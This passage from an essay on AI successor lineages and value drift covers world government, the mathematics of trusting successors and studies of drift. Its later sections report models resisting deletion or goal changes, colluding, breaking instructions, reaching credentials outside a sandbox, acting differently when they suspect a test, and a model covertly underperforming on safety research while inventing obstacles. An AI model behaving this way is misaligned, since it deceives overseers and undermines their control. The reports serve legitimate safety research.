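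Even without a hostile faction, the government might get worse at its job. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson observes that many kinds of systems tend to innovate and grow while others decay and die, and he argues that the risk of such decay should count as a drawback of global governance. Assadi notes that firms, legal systems and software all seem to decay, and a world government would lack the competition that might keep it performing well. Restoring an AI from a stored copy could undo damage to the AI, but it would not fix outdated laws.

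### Distant colonies and rivals from elsewhere

A round trip to a colony 25 light-years away takes at least fifty years, so a central government could not respond quickly to a rebellion there. Bostrom therefore suggests that the singleton give every colonizer it sends out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, one of which would require any offspring to share that desire. The checks on offspring would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could also postpone large-scale colonization until it had the technology for these measures.

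The total risk depends on how fast the chance approaches zero. In a single line of colonies, a constant 1% chance per generation would again add up to about 40% over fifty generations. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each generation, the total risk stays below 2% however long the line continues. If the chance falls more slowly, as 1% divided by the generation number, the total risk is about 4% after fifty generations and 13% after a million, and it keeps growing towards 100%.

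The requirement becomes stricter as colonies multiply. If their number doubles every generation, the chance of defection per colony must fall by more than half each time, or the expected number of defectors will grow without limit. As Hanson pointed out, colonists who leave fast enough may be impossible to catch, so even a few could matter. Bostrom reasonably calls this a technical problem, but careful builders face the same one. A singleton could take as long as it needed to solve it, but its authority over distant colonies would still depend on faithful successors.

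Alien civilizations could also end a singleton's freedom from competition. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the same difficulty arises whenever civilizations from different planets meet. A civilization that had suppressed its own expansion might lose to one that hadn't. Carlsmith accepts this but guesses that life is so rare that we may never meet another civilization. The singleton could also prepare by claiming territory quickly and deciding later how to use it. Unlike competing lineages, it could make that decision once, without the risk that a neighbour at home would get ahead.

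### Tyranny and stagnation

A singleton might be worse than the competition it replaced. Bostrom writes that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", so if it goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad. When a single state fails, other states may overtake it, invade it or give it better ideas. Some of its people can leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. The subjects of a bad singleton would have none of these remedies. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by preserving different societies within itself, but a bad one would have no reason to.

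The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a global totalitarian state might also be unusually stable. Because it would have no rivals, it could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind. Stagnation might protect it, because a government that avoids all change doesn't have to work out which changes would threaten its rule. Carlsmith compares the suppression of possible rivals to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him.

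Carlsmith advises judging an attempt at control by all its likely results, including the bad ones. As a rough calculation, suppose a good singleton is worth 1, a bad one 0, and open competition some fraction v. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of a good singleton is above v. The commenter who put the expected loss from unchecked locusts at about 20% should therefore want a singleton only if it had more than an 80% chance of being good. Someone who expected competition to destroy nearly everything of value would accept a much lower chance. Both would need a higher chance if a bad singleton could be worse than nothing.

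Carlsmith still favours limits on competition from expansion-maximizers. Assadi is more cautious and suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be better than promoting world government. He also suspects that people today can do little about value erosion. If decision makers have little power to shape history, erosion is more concerning, but good decisions are also less likely to prevent it.

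### Narrower measures

Competitors could remove part of the reason to hurry, without a general government, by dividing unclaimed resources before anyone reached them. If each lineage in the treaty game had a secure right to 50 units, hurrying would lower the value of a lineage's share from 50 to 30, and even an expansion-maximizer would gain nothing by hurrying, since it would get 50 either way. Inspectors would only have to watch for trespassing, not read an AI's goals. But a lineage that developed faster on its own territory might become strong enough to ignore the boundary, and in space, as Hanson argued, nobody may be able to enforce a claim before landing.

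Lineages could also share the work of checking successors. Bostrom describes a "safety pact", in which an agent lets others it trusts reverse its self-modifications if they judge that it would not have approved the changes beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself as the overseer. Competitors would trust each other less, but each would only need evidence that the other had not skipped its checks to save time, even if they disagreed about values.

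Such evidence can be faked. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for a fictional disarmament treaty. The software was supposed to compare an object with a real warhead and answer only yes or no, so that inspectors learned nothing else. Contestants had to hide a flaw in the code from expert reviewers. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon.

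Some people expect AI systems to avoid such tricks by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because future systems may resemble today's machine learning models, and their "code" may be hardly more readable to them than our brains are to us. Competitors could also enforce an agreement without reading each other's code. They could deposit money or other resources in advance and forfeit them if they broke the agreement, as Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed for environmental treaties. Or they could jointly build "treaty bots", autonomous robots that enforce the agreement, though the contest shows why each side would worry about what the other had put into them.

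Faster checking might do more than better penalties. If shared tools made checking almost as fast as hurrying, a lineage that hurried alone could no longer take 90 units, and any lineage that cared about its goals would have no reason to cheat. A lineage that only wanted to expand would still hurry to gain whatever small lead remained.

Bostrom supports laws against powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values, but only as an addition to other measures. Preventing the creation of an expansion-maximizer would be easier than deterring one that already had large resources. But people might not recognize it, because before it gained a lead it could behave like any other ambitious system. A ban would also need a threshold, since an AI may value growth only slightly more than its builder did. Such small increases could add up over generations without any one of them breaking the rule.

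Negotiations between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 were at a much earlier stage. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

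US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. A channel for incidents could help each country learn when something has gone wrong in the other. But none of these reported commitments sets rules for how AI systems build their successors or penalties for skipping the checks.

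## The view that changed values may still be worth having

Using treaties or a world government to prevent the loss of present values is worth the dangers only if that loss would be bad. Some writers doubt that it would be a catastrophe. Their case combines a prediction about which traits would survive competition among AI lineages with a judgment about which traits matter. Evidence can help test the prediction but can't settle the judgment. Two people who agree that the winning AIs will care only about growth may still disagree about whether such a future would be worth anything. Others may agree that only conscious minds matter but disagree about whether the winners will be conscious.

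### Hanson on strange descendants

In 2008 Hanson declined to praise or condemn the future he had described, but he has since argued for letting descendants change. His Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) describes human-level AIs as our descendants rather than a rival species. He uses "genes" broadly, to mean whatever in us codes for our behaviour and that of our descendants, and he thinks most of that has been in culture for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AI systems tendencies such as laughter, love, friendship and law, because they want to share a world with these systems. He expects the systems to pass those tendencies on to the successors they build.

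In *AI is Acceleration*, he adds that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually won most conflicts with them. Ancestors still made great sacrifices for their descendants. He expects AI to continue this pattern faster, and says that stopping it would take "unprecedented powers over descendants". In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, he used the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that would use detailed control to prevent unwanted changes in values. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he writes that keeping digital minds servile and their culture tied to ours looks to him like slavery.

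Hanson also thinks the values people want to protect are in poor condition. In his view, the dominant world culture has so little variety and faces such weak selection that it is drifting into dysfunction. He expects population to fall, innovation to pause, and small, fertile groups such as the Amish, who double about every two decades, then to take over. He would welcome a large population of digital minds living near subsistence because it would restore strong selection.

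History supports this position less than it seems to. People judge past changes by the values those changes produced, so they were always likely to approve. The people whose values changed also had much the same kind of brain throughout. A reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* suggested that a Neolithic hunter-gatherer who saw the modern world would still recognize families, love and beauty, and could care about it. But the hunter-gatherer would see nothing to care about in a future of spotless, empty houses, which machines that valued only housekeeping might produce.

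Hanson's appeal to ancestry is weaker still. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, says he misses a basic distinction. An AI could inherit our markets and inquiry without our capacity for joy, whatever we call its relationship to us. Another reader asked why therapsids, the extinct ancestors of mammals, should have cared whether there would be mice 200 million years later. Natural selection determines which traits spread, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to want those traits to spread.

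Hanson's best argument is about consistency. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that minds capable of joy are rare among possible minds. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that this reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by training or selection, including human ones. He thinks joy is probably common, and that people may have a long time in which to reward good behaviour and respond to bad. Carlsmith accepts the comparison between AIs and human descendants for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion. If future humans would also drift until their world was worthless by our standards, people who care about the future would have a reason to steer both. Hanson's argument therefore shows that the two cases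 may deserve similar treatment, but not that people should stop trying to steer either.

### Land's claim that the drives are what matters

The philosopher Nick Land goes further than Hanson. He rejects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence puts almost no limit on an agent's goals. In *Against Orthogonality*, an essay excerpted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he describes the thesis as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. He argues that even its supporters admit that some values belong to advanced intelligence itself, above all the drives Omohundro described, to improve oneself and acquire resources. Land treats these drives as values in their own right rather than as means, as Omohundro does.

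Land also imagines that Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him more intelligent but might change his values in unknown ways, and concludes that he should take it. One critic replied that Gandhi has other options, such as looking for the way to become smarter that is least likely to change what he cares about. Another reader pointed out that thinking hard about ethics can also change a person's values. Both points are fair, but a change reached by weighing reasons is easier to endorse beforehand than one with unknown effects.

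A defender of Land argues that a universe of paper clips would be worthless because paper clips are inert, whereas the growth of intelligence and complexity is the only process we know of that creates new value. This is a claim about what is good, and it doesn't follow from the prediction that competition will turn the drives into ends in themselves, which someone could accept and still find horrifying.

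Carlsmith takes the prediction seriously but rejects the ideal. He says that power and goodness are different concepts, so showing that something wins does not show that it is good. Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* notes that Land's opponents include both defenders of orthogonality and neorationalists, who think a true intelligence could reshape its own goals without end. Both groups hold that facts alone cannot tell us what ought to be. Carlsmith suspects that intelligence and goals may be less independent than the orthogonality thesis implies, but he thinks critics need to offer a workable alternative.

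### Why competition might also remove fanatics

The LessWrong post on values and competition offers more modest reassurance. If careless builders have the advantage, a mind with one fixed goal, such as making paper clips, will lose to minds that are less careful about preserving their goals. Continued competition would therefore make it less likely that a single system turns the universe into one arbitrary product. Values would keep diversifying, in conditions somewhat like those that produced human beings. The author suggests thinking of the winners as an unknown alien species, and guesses that a future under their control would be worth, on average, about 10% as much as one under human control.

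This reassurance, like the danger, assumes that checking successors' values is hard. If checking becomes easy, a lineage devoted to paper clips can survive as well as one devoted to human welfare. The argument also gives some protection against fanatics with demanding goals, but none against a mind that wants only to expand through successors of any kind, because competition would favour it.

The 10% figure is a guess with no calculation behind it, and it still means losing nine-tenths of what the future could be worth. The earlier comparison with a singleton implies that someone who values open competition at 0.1 should prefer a singleton with more than a 10% chance of being good. The post therefore gives a reason to fear competition less than a universe of paper clips, but little reason to welcome it.

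The author also argues that competition can lead to different outcomes from different starting points. Agents compete mostly with one another, so several different arrangements can each be stable once they exist. Animals today still have genes and habits inherited from organisms that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite harsh selection ever since. The first AI systems might also pass on lasting traits, though nobody could predict which ones.

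### Building successors we would welcome

The author proposes that if no particular goal is likely to survive unchanged, developers should build AI systems whose flourishing would be good in itself. Such a "good successor" would be valuable even if it pursued its own interests, unlike an aligned AI, which is valuable because it serves its operators. A child's life is similarly valuable whether or not the child carries out its parents' plans. The author compares relying on alignment alone to valuing a sociopath trained to do good things.

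Accurate emulations of human brains would qualify, but the author doubts that they will arrive before human-level AI. The alternative is to build AI that resembles the brain in morally relevant ways. The author suspects that most mammal species, if made more intelligent and uploaded, would produce a civilization we would consider valuable, so a fairly wide range of minds may be acceptable. Some researchers are trying to work out how the brain produces human values. If it does so through a simple algorithm, copying that algorithm into software might be enough. AI systems with limited abilities and agreements to delay could provide time for this work.

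Better successors could matter as much as a better chance of keeping control. Suppose people have an even chance of keeping control, and a future in which they lose it is worth 10% as much as one in which they keep it. The expected value is then 55% of that of a future with control. Successors good enough to raise the 10% to 20% would increase it to 60%. To gain as much through control alone, people would have to raise their chance of keeping it from 50% to about 56%.

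A commenter warned that the first emulations might all be copies of one selfish trillionaire. The author thought even this might turn out acceptably, because the copies would have millennia to reflect and might become more generous. The commenter preferred an AI with the simple goal of increasing others' ability to achieve whatever they want, because simpler goals should be easier to preserve.

In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview with Faggella, Hanson argues that a worthy successor must be able to adapt. That requirement exposes a gap in the proposal, because even a good first successor has to build others under competition. Its good qualities are likely to last only if they help it compete or require almost no extra resources.

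### Which goods competence requires

Carlsmith asks which good things might survive even if selection constantly favoured agents that value power and growth. Intelligence is the most likely to survive, because such agents would have to keep learning to build spacecraft and solve new problems faster than their rivals. A questioner suggested that a superintelligence might instead release a mindless blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible but thought selection would probably favour intelligence once there were capable rivals.

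Consciousness is harder to assess. If any agent that can model itself and examine its own thinking is conscious, a competent system may have to be conscious. But a system might do the same work without experience, as in Bostrom's scenario of unconscious outsourcers. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) distinguishes subjective feeling from the ability to report on one's own thinking, which programmers could already build in a simple form in the 1980s. He argues that living things feel because they must constantly maintain themselves and can fail. Today's language models have no such stake in what happens to them, so he sees no reason to think they feel anything.

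On that theory, open competition might eventually create feeling, because AI lineages would have to secure their own energy and hardware or disappear. But a lineage could have something at stake even if none of its individual systems did, just as a company can go bankrupt without its accounting program suffering.

Agents might feel pleasure when they get what they want, though Carlsmith is less hopeful about this than about consciousness. Heylighen explains how pleasure could have evolved. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, so the taste prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. An artificial agent also needs signals that steer it away from harm, but it is unclear whether those signals have to feel like anything. If they do, pain would survive along with pleasure, and the argument gives no reason to expect more pleasure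 than pain. Carlsmith compares the result to nature, which some people admire and others find terrible.

The case for beauty is weaker. Some people equate beauty with elegant function, as in a gazelle. Carlsmith answers that missiles aren't very beautiful and factories are only fairly beautiful. Even where efficient things are beautiful, an agent can be competent without enjoying looking at them.

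There is a much stronger case that cooperation would survive competition, because agents that can make and keep agreements gain from trade and avoid wasteful fights. Tens of trillions of cells cooperate in a human body, which shows that cooperation can last through a huge number of replications, but cells don't need affection to cooperate. Carlsmith also points out that the usefulness of cooperation doesn't protect the weak, who have little to offer in return. Competition might therefore preserve reliable cooperation but remove friendship and mercy.

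Diversity could survive because there may be no single best competitor. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and three strategies can each beat one of the others and lose to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. A world of constantly changing strategies would at least avoid the sameness that people dislike in a universe of paper clips. Diversity is less likely to survive on Hanson's frontier, where everyone faces nearly the same task and those who do it differently fall behind. People who think only experience matters would also see little value in variety among unconscious machines.

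### When traits that go together come apart

The main objection to these hopes is that a trait can accompany fitness without being necessary for it, and strong selection for fitness will then eliminate the trait. Heylighen gives an example of Goodhart's law, in which scientists are judged by how many papers they publish. The number is a rough measure of their work until it becomes a target, after which they publish more papers of lower quality. Similarly, sweetness once indicated nourishing food, but people now enjoy sweeteners that provide no nourishment.

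In the discussion of Hanson's 2025 essay, Falk Lieder argued that such failures are predictable because evolution gave animals simple detectors for useful things, and new products can trigger them. Erich Grunewald replied that this explains sweeteners but not poetry, comedy or monasticism. If many of the things people value are by-products of this kind, there is little reason to expect another selection process to produce them.

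Competition need not destroy a good trait that is only loosely connected with fitness. Suppose that power and some good trait are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. Agents five standard deviations above average in power will then be, on average, four standard deviations above average in the good trait. Choosing the most powerful agents would still select for the good trait, only less strongly. The larger danger comes from new designs that provide the same power without the trait.

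Play is a simple invented example. Suppose young animals that play for two hours a day become better hunters, so selection preserves play. A later AI might learn the same skills from recorded data. If a lineage's growth factor is proportional to the time it spends working, one that still plays for two hours a day has a growth factor about 8% smaller than one that works all twenty-four hours. After fifty generations, it is about 1.3% as large as the other lineage. The outcome depends on whether anyone finds a substitute for play, and a population that designs its own successors can search for one deliberately.

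A reader of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* argued that good things will survive only if minds that value fun choose to create other minds that value it. The reader compared expecting good things to appear anyway to expecting randomly assembled iron to form an engine. The comparison fits random drift better than selection, because selection would reliably produce whatever traits competence requires. But it does apply to any good thing that has a more efficient substitute. Nobody knows whether consciousness has one, and Carlsmith thinks people should not simply allow unrestrained competition, because it could plausibly be very bad.

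## Whether an AI can pass its goals on intact

Careless builders outcompete careful ones only if faithful successors are hard to make. Strategy stealing and Bostrom's singleton both depend on goals surviving many handovers, so they work only if faithful successors are fairly easy to make. Mathematicians have studied a simplified version of the problem, in which an ideal agent must decide whether to trust its successor. Other researchers have measured how real models change over repeated updates.

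### Trusting a successor by proof

An agent "tiles" if it builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that for an agent that reasons by logic to trust these descendants, it must be able to prove that everything they conclude will be true. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed why such a proof is hard to find.

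Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, because the successor will meet situations the agent didn't foresee. So it tries a general argument. The successor will act only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. Whatever T proves is true. Therefore the successor's actions will achieve the goal.

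The middle step is the problem. The agent reasons from T, so it would have to derive from T that T's own proofs are reliable. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits this severely. For any statement S:

if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S

Unless the agent can already prove S, it therefore cannot show that a proof of S would be reliable. To approve the successor, it would have to work out for itself that each of the successor's actions achieves the goal, leaving the successor nothing to work out. If T proved its own reliability for every statement, it would also prove false statements, such as 0 = 1.

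Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered some ways around the obstacle. The simplest is to give the builder stronger axioms than its successor. An agent that assumes T plus the reliability of T can approve a successor that uses T alone, but that successor can only approve offspring that use something weaker still. An agent that starts with a hundred such layers can hand over a hundred times, and each descendant can prove less than its builder could. That would be enough for the critic who expected only a handful of handovers, but not for a lineage meant to continue forever. A more ingenious method leaves the number of layers unspecified, which lets builder and successor use the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered this only a partial answer, and they left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve a successor.

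An AI can also trust its successor too easily. In *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), Yudkowsky imagined an agent that wants someone to press a button eventually. It proves that its successor will make sure of this, so it leaves the button alone. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

Real AI systems act without waiting for proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. They say that a builder trusts its successor if it wouldn't modify the successor when given the chance. They sketch proofs for agents that use updateless decision theory, which do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would face.

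In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. It then gains nothing by modifying itself, provided that its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, so the agent never has to rely on a later one whose outcome it can't predict.

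A more realistic agent decides about one situation at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between, and someone tells it which choice it is making. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it picks red the other time, it does better on average by picking red now, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. The proof for this agent has to assume that no such traps arise, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". So logic doesn't rule out justified trust in a successor, but the theory doesn't yet give builders a way to achieve it.

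### How small errors can grow

Omohundro argued informally that agents will protect their goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents of a particular design. At every step in their model, an agent chooses an action and the policy or utility function it will use next.

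An agent fails to protect its goals if it scores each future moment by the goals it will have then. Its best plan is then to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the highest score. For example, a chess-playing system might find a bug in its interface that lets it set its score permanently to the maximum, after which it has no reason to win at chess. An agent can also fail if it overlooks how changing itself will affect its later behaviour. It is then indifferent between changing and staying the same, and it may damage itself by accident.

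The theorem covers an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goals. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original goals. This agent would leave the bug alone, because a version with a permanent top score would play worse chess. It might still tamper with the chess program, which the theorem doesn't cover. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the agent would resist people who wanted to correct a mistake in its goals.

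The theorem assumes that the agent never makes a worse choice than it could have made. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped that assumption. They found that if an agent's decisions can fall short of the best available by a small amount ε, its loss at step t can be as large as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives the present worth of a reward one step later. The agent can gain at most 1 per step, so the most value it can expect, or lose, is 1 / (1 − γ).

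The growth comes from discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step, a loss that begins fifty steps from now counts about 0.5% as much as the same loss starting today. An agent that tolerates small mistakes may therefore accept a change to itself that will do great harm later, because the discounted harm looks small when it makes the choice.

Other imperfections don't grow in this way. An agent that always makes the best choice by its own standards, but is slightly wrong about what people value, can lose at most 2ε / (1 − γ), however long it runs. The same is true in kind of an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or a slightly wrong discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the worst cases are these:

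| Step | Value lost if choices are slightly wrong | Value lost if the agent is slightly wrong about human values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 2% |
| 40 | 6% | 2% |
| 60 | 50% | 2% |
| 67 | 100% | 2% |

A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, an error of the same relative size takes nearly 700 steps to become a total loss.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can change anything about itself and that nobody can correct it. If people restored the original agent every ten steps, and it could not prevent them, the worst-case loss in the example would never exceed 0.3%. The theory gives some support both to the careless-builder argument, because sloppy choices about successors can compound, and to Assadi's suggestion of resetting a system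 that has drifted.

### Drift from instructions and experience

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested how much a record of past successes, which a successor might inherit, can change a model's trained behavior. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool when solving mathematics problems. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 units from the model's reward, and answering directly subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. They then gave the model up to five rounds of easy problems, adding the results to its prompt, before testing it on hard ones.

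| Model | Tool use before | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without the extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained on pairs of good and bad answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Both trained models were more accurate than the untrained one at first and less accurate by the end, though their accuracy fluctuated in between. Han and colleagues describe the change as a drift towards self-interested strategies, but the payoffs don't fully support this. By the end, the model trained by reinforcement learning saved about 0.2 units per hard problem by using the tool less, but lost about 0.7 through wrong answers. It had applied a lesson from easy problems to hard ones, where it didn't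 hold. Competition for the same rewards would have worked against this change.

In another test, eight copies of a larger model chose whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them joined in. When four colluders were enough, 76.8% of the untrained copies colluded in the first round. Reinforcement learning against collusion reduced this to 35.7%. Over three rounds, collusion rose again when two or four colluders were enough, because the copies could see that it had worked. When six or eight were needed, early failures often reduced collusion almost to zero.

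The models' parameters never changed, so deleting the history would have undone the drift. Starting each successor with an empty history could limit this kind of drift, but successors would also lose what their predecessors had learned.

Written instructions may be less durable than trained values. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three commercial models twelve consecutive coding tasks and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the other value. When the instruction favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so every time. It drifted much less when the two values were swapped. But trained values are not always more durable. Grok Code Fast 1 stopped following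 an instruction to anonymize personal data when comments argued that the full data would be more useful.

Saebo and colleagues studied single sessions, with no successors. Still, their results suggest that a builder that only writes down its goals for a successor can't count on the successor to follow them, especially if training has given the successor different values.

The experiment in *SAHOO* was longer, with up to 20 rounds on each of 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering. In each round, Qwen3-8B received an assessment of its previous answer and a prompt to improve it. The framework compared each new answer with the model's first one, using a drift index that weights changes in meaning at 38%, shifts in the overall distribution of answers at 29%, changes in layout at 21% and changes in vocabulary at 12%.

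Drift rose for the first three to five rounds and then levelled off, averaging about 0.34, below the alarm threshold of 0.44. Answer quality improved by 18% in programming and 17% in mathematics, but only 4% in truthfulness. The model broke the rules 170 times, always on truthfulness tasks, and more than half the violations were fabrications.

This is weaker evidence of preserved goals than it seems. The index measures how much an answer has changed, and an answer may change because it has become correct. The experiment had no comparison group without safeguards, so it can't show that the safeguards kept drift low. The paper also gives conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled within 20 rounds. The improvements came from prompts, apparently without retraining, so the result may not apply to lineages that change their parameters.

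### Drift through retraining

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studied a setup closer to a real lineage, because each retrained model taught the next. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt with some extra text, and the student learns to imitate the teacher's choice of words without seeing that text. The updated student then becomes the next teacher.

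The researchers used twenty harmful requests that the models at first refused or answered safely. The extra text was a harmless phrase, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The researchers then measured how often the models complied with 440 other unsafe requests. With "Excellent" as the phrase, compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B. It rose less, to between 47% and 57%, when the models trained on answers written without the phrase. Performance on mathematics and following instructions stayed intact, so a test of the models' abilities would not have revealed the change.

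Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a simulated user who accepted the refusals and praised them. Compliance still rose to as much as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not produce the effect, but harmless requests selected by a particular method raised Qwen3 14B's compliance to 83%. The effect was stronger in larger models, and compliance rose by up to 64 percentage points in the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. This is some evidence that fidelity will not improve automatically as systems become more capable.

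The researchers' tentative explanation is that the phrase slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and each round amplifies the change. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly affects those first words. The phrase "Do not help with my request" didn't increase compliance, perhaps because it made the usual opening of a refusal even more likely.

The reported figures come from the stage of training when the models behaved worst. Models trained for long enough began to produce nonsense. Nobody tried to detect or correct the change as it happened, and the models did not compete with each other, so the copying term of the Price equation accounts for all of the loss.

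A hypothetical example shows how such a change could go unnoticed. If each round raised the odds of compliance by a tenth, compliance would rise from 31% to 97% in about 45 rounds, but no single round would add more than 2.4 percentage points. An inspector who allowed each model to differ from the previous one by up to 3 points would pass every model. If the inspector applied the same limit but compared each model with the original, as Forethought proposes, the process would stop after two rounds.

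Inspecting the training data might not do much to reveal which traits a successor will pick up. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned it. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and a small Qwen model. The researchers did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models. A successor that starts from its builder's parameters would therefore be more likely to pick up traits this way than one built from scratch.

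Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If that is correct, lineages that retrain whole networks are less at risk. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for its customers, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the explanation applies to the GPT models.

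Hidden transmission can help or harm fidelity, because a builder could pass on good traits that it never managed to write down as well as faults that nobody had noticed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that subliminal learning requires a teacher that already has the trait, whereas the models in their experiment started out safe.

### Whether a model tries to preserve itself

These experiments leave out the builder's own wishes, which were central to Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) found that training can change what a model tries to preserve. Hao and Ho trained five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version of the training text, "I" meant the model's parameters, the process now running, the model family, the model's goal or the model's preferences. The text contained no wishes,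 intentions or value judgments.

The models became more protective of whatever they had been trained to identify with. Those that identified with their parameters became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete them, and those that identified with their goal became 8 points more likely to reject a new goal. But the models that identified with their goal agreed 95% of the time to be shut down and have an identical system take over their work, compared with 47% for models without this training. Bostrom expected similar behavior from software that cares more about its goal than about any particular copy of itself.

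Hao and Ho also gave the models control over a successor. Models that identified with something that can exist in many copies, such as a goal, tended to build the successor as their own continuation. All of this evidence comes from choices in written scenarios, so it doesn't show that the models could have built what they chose. It does suggest that training can strengthen or weaken a model's interest in faithful successors. A lineage might lose that interest by accident, and its later members would then stop checking their successors, like the indifferent builders in the earlier example.

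### Successive commercial models

Tests of successive commercial models give some idea of how behaviour changes between generations. Anthropic tested several of its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment meant to be closed off from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026).

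A bad trait therefore need not persist from one release to the next. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict, and some of its good behaviour may depend on recognizing the test.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as capabilities research, but about 10% when they described it as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

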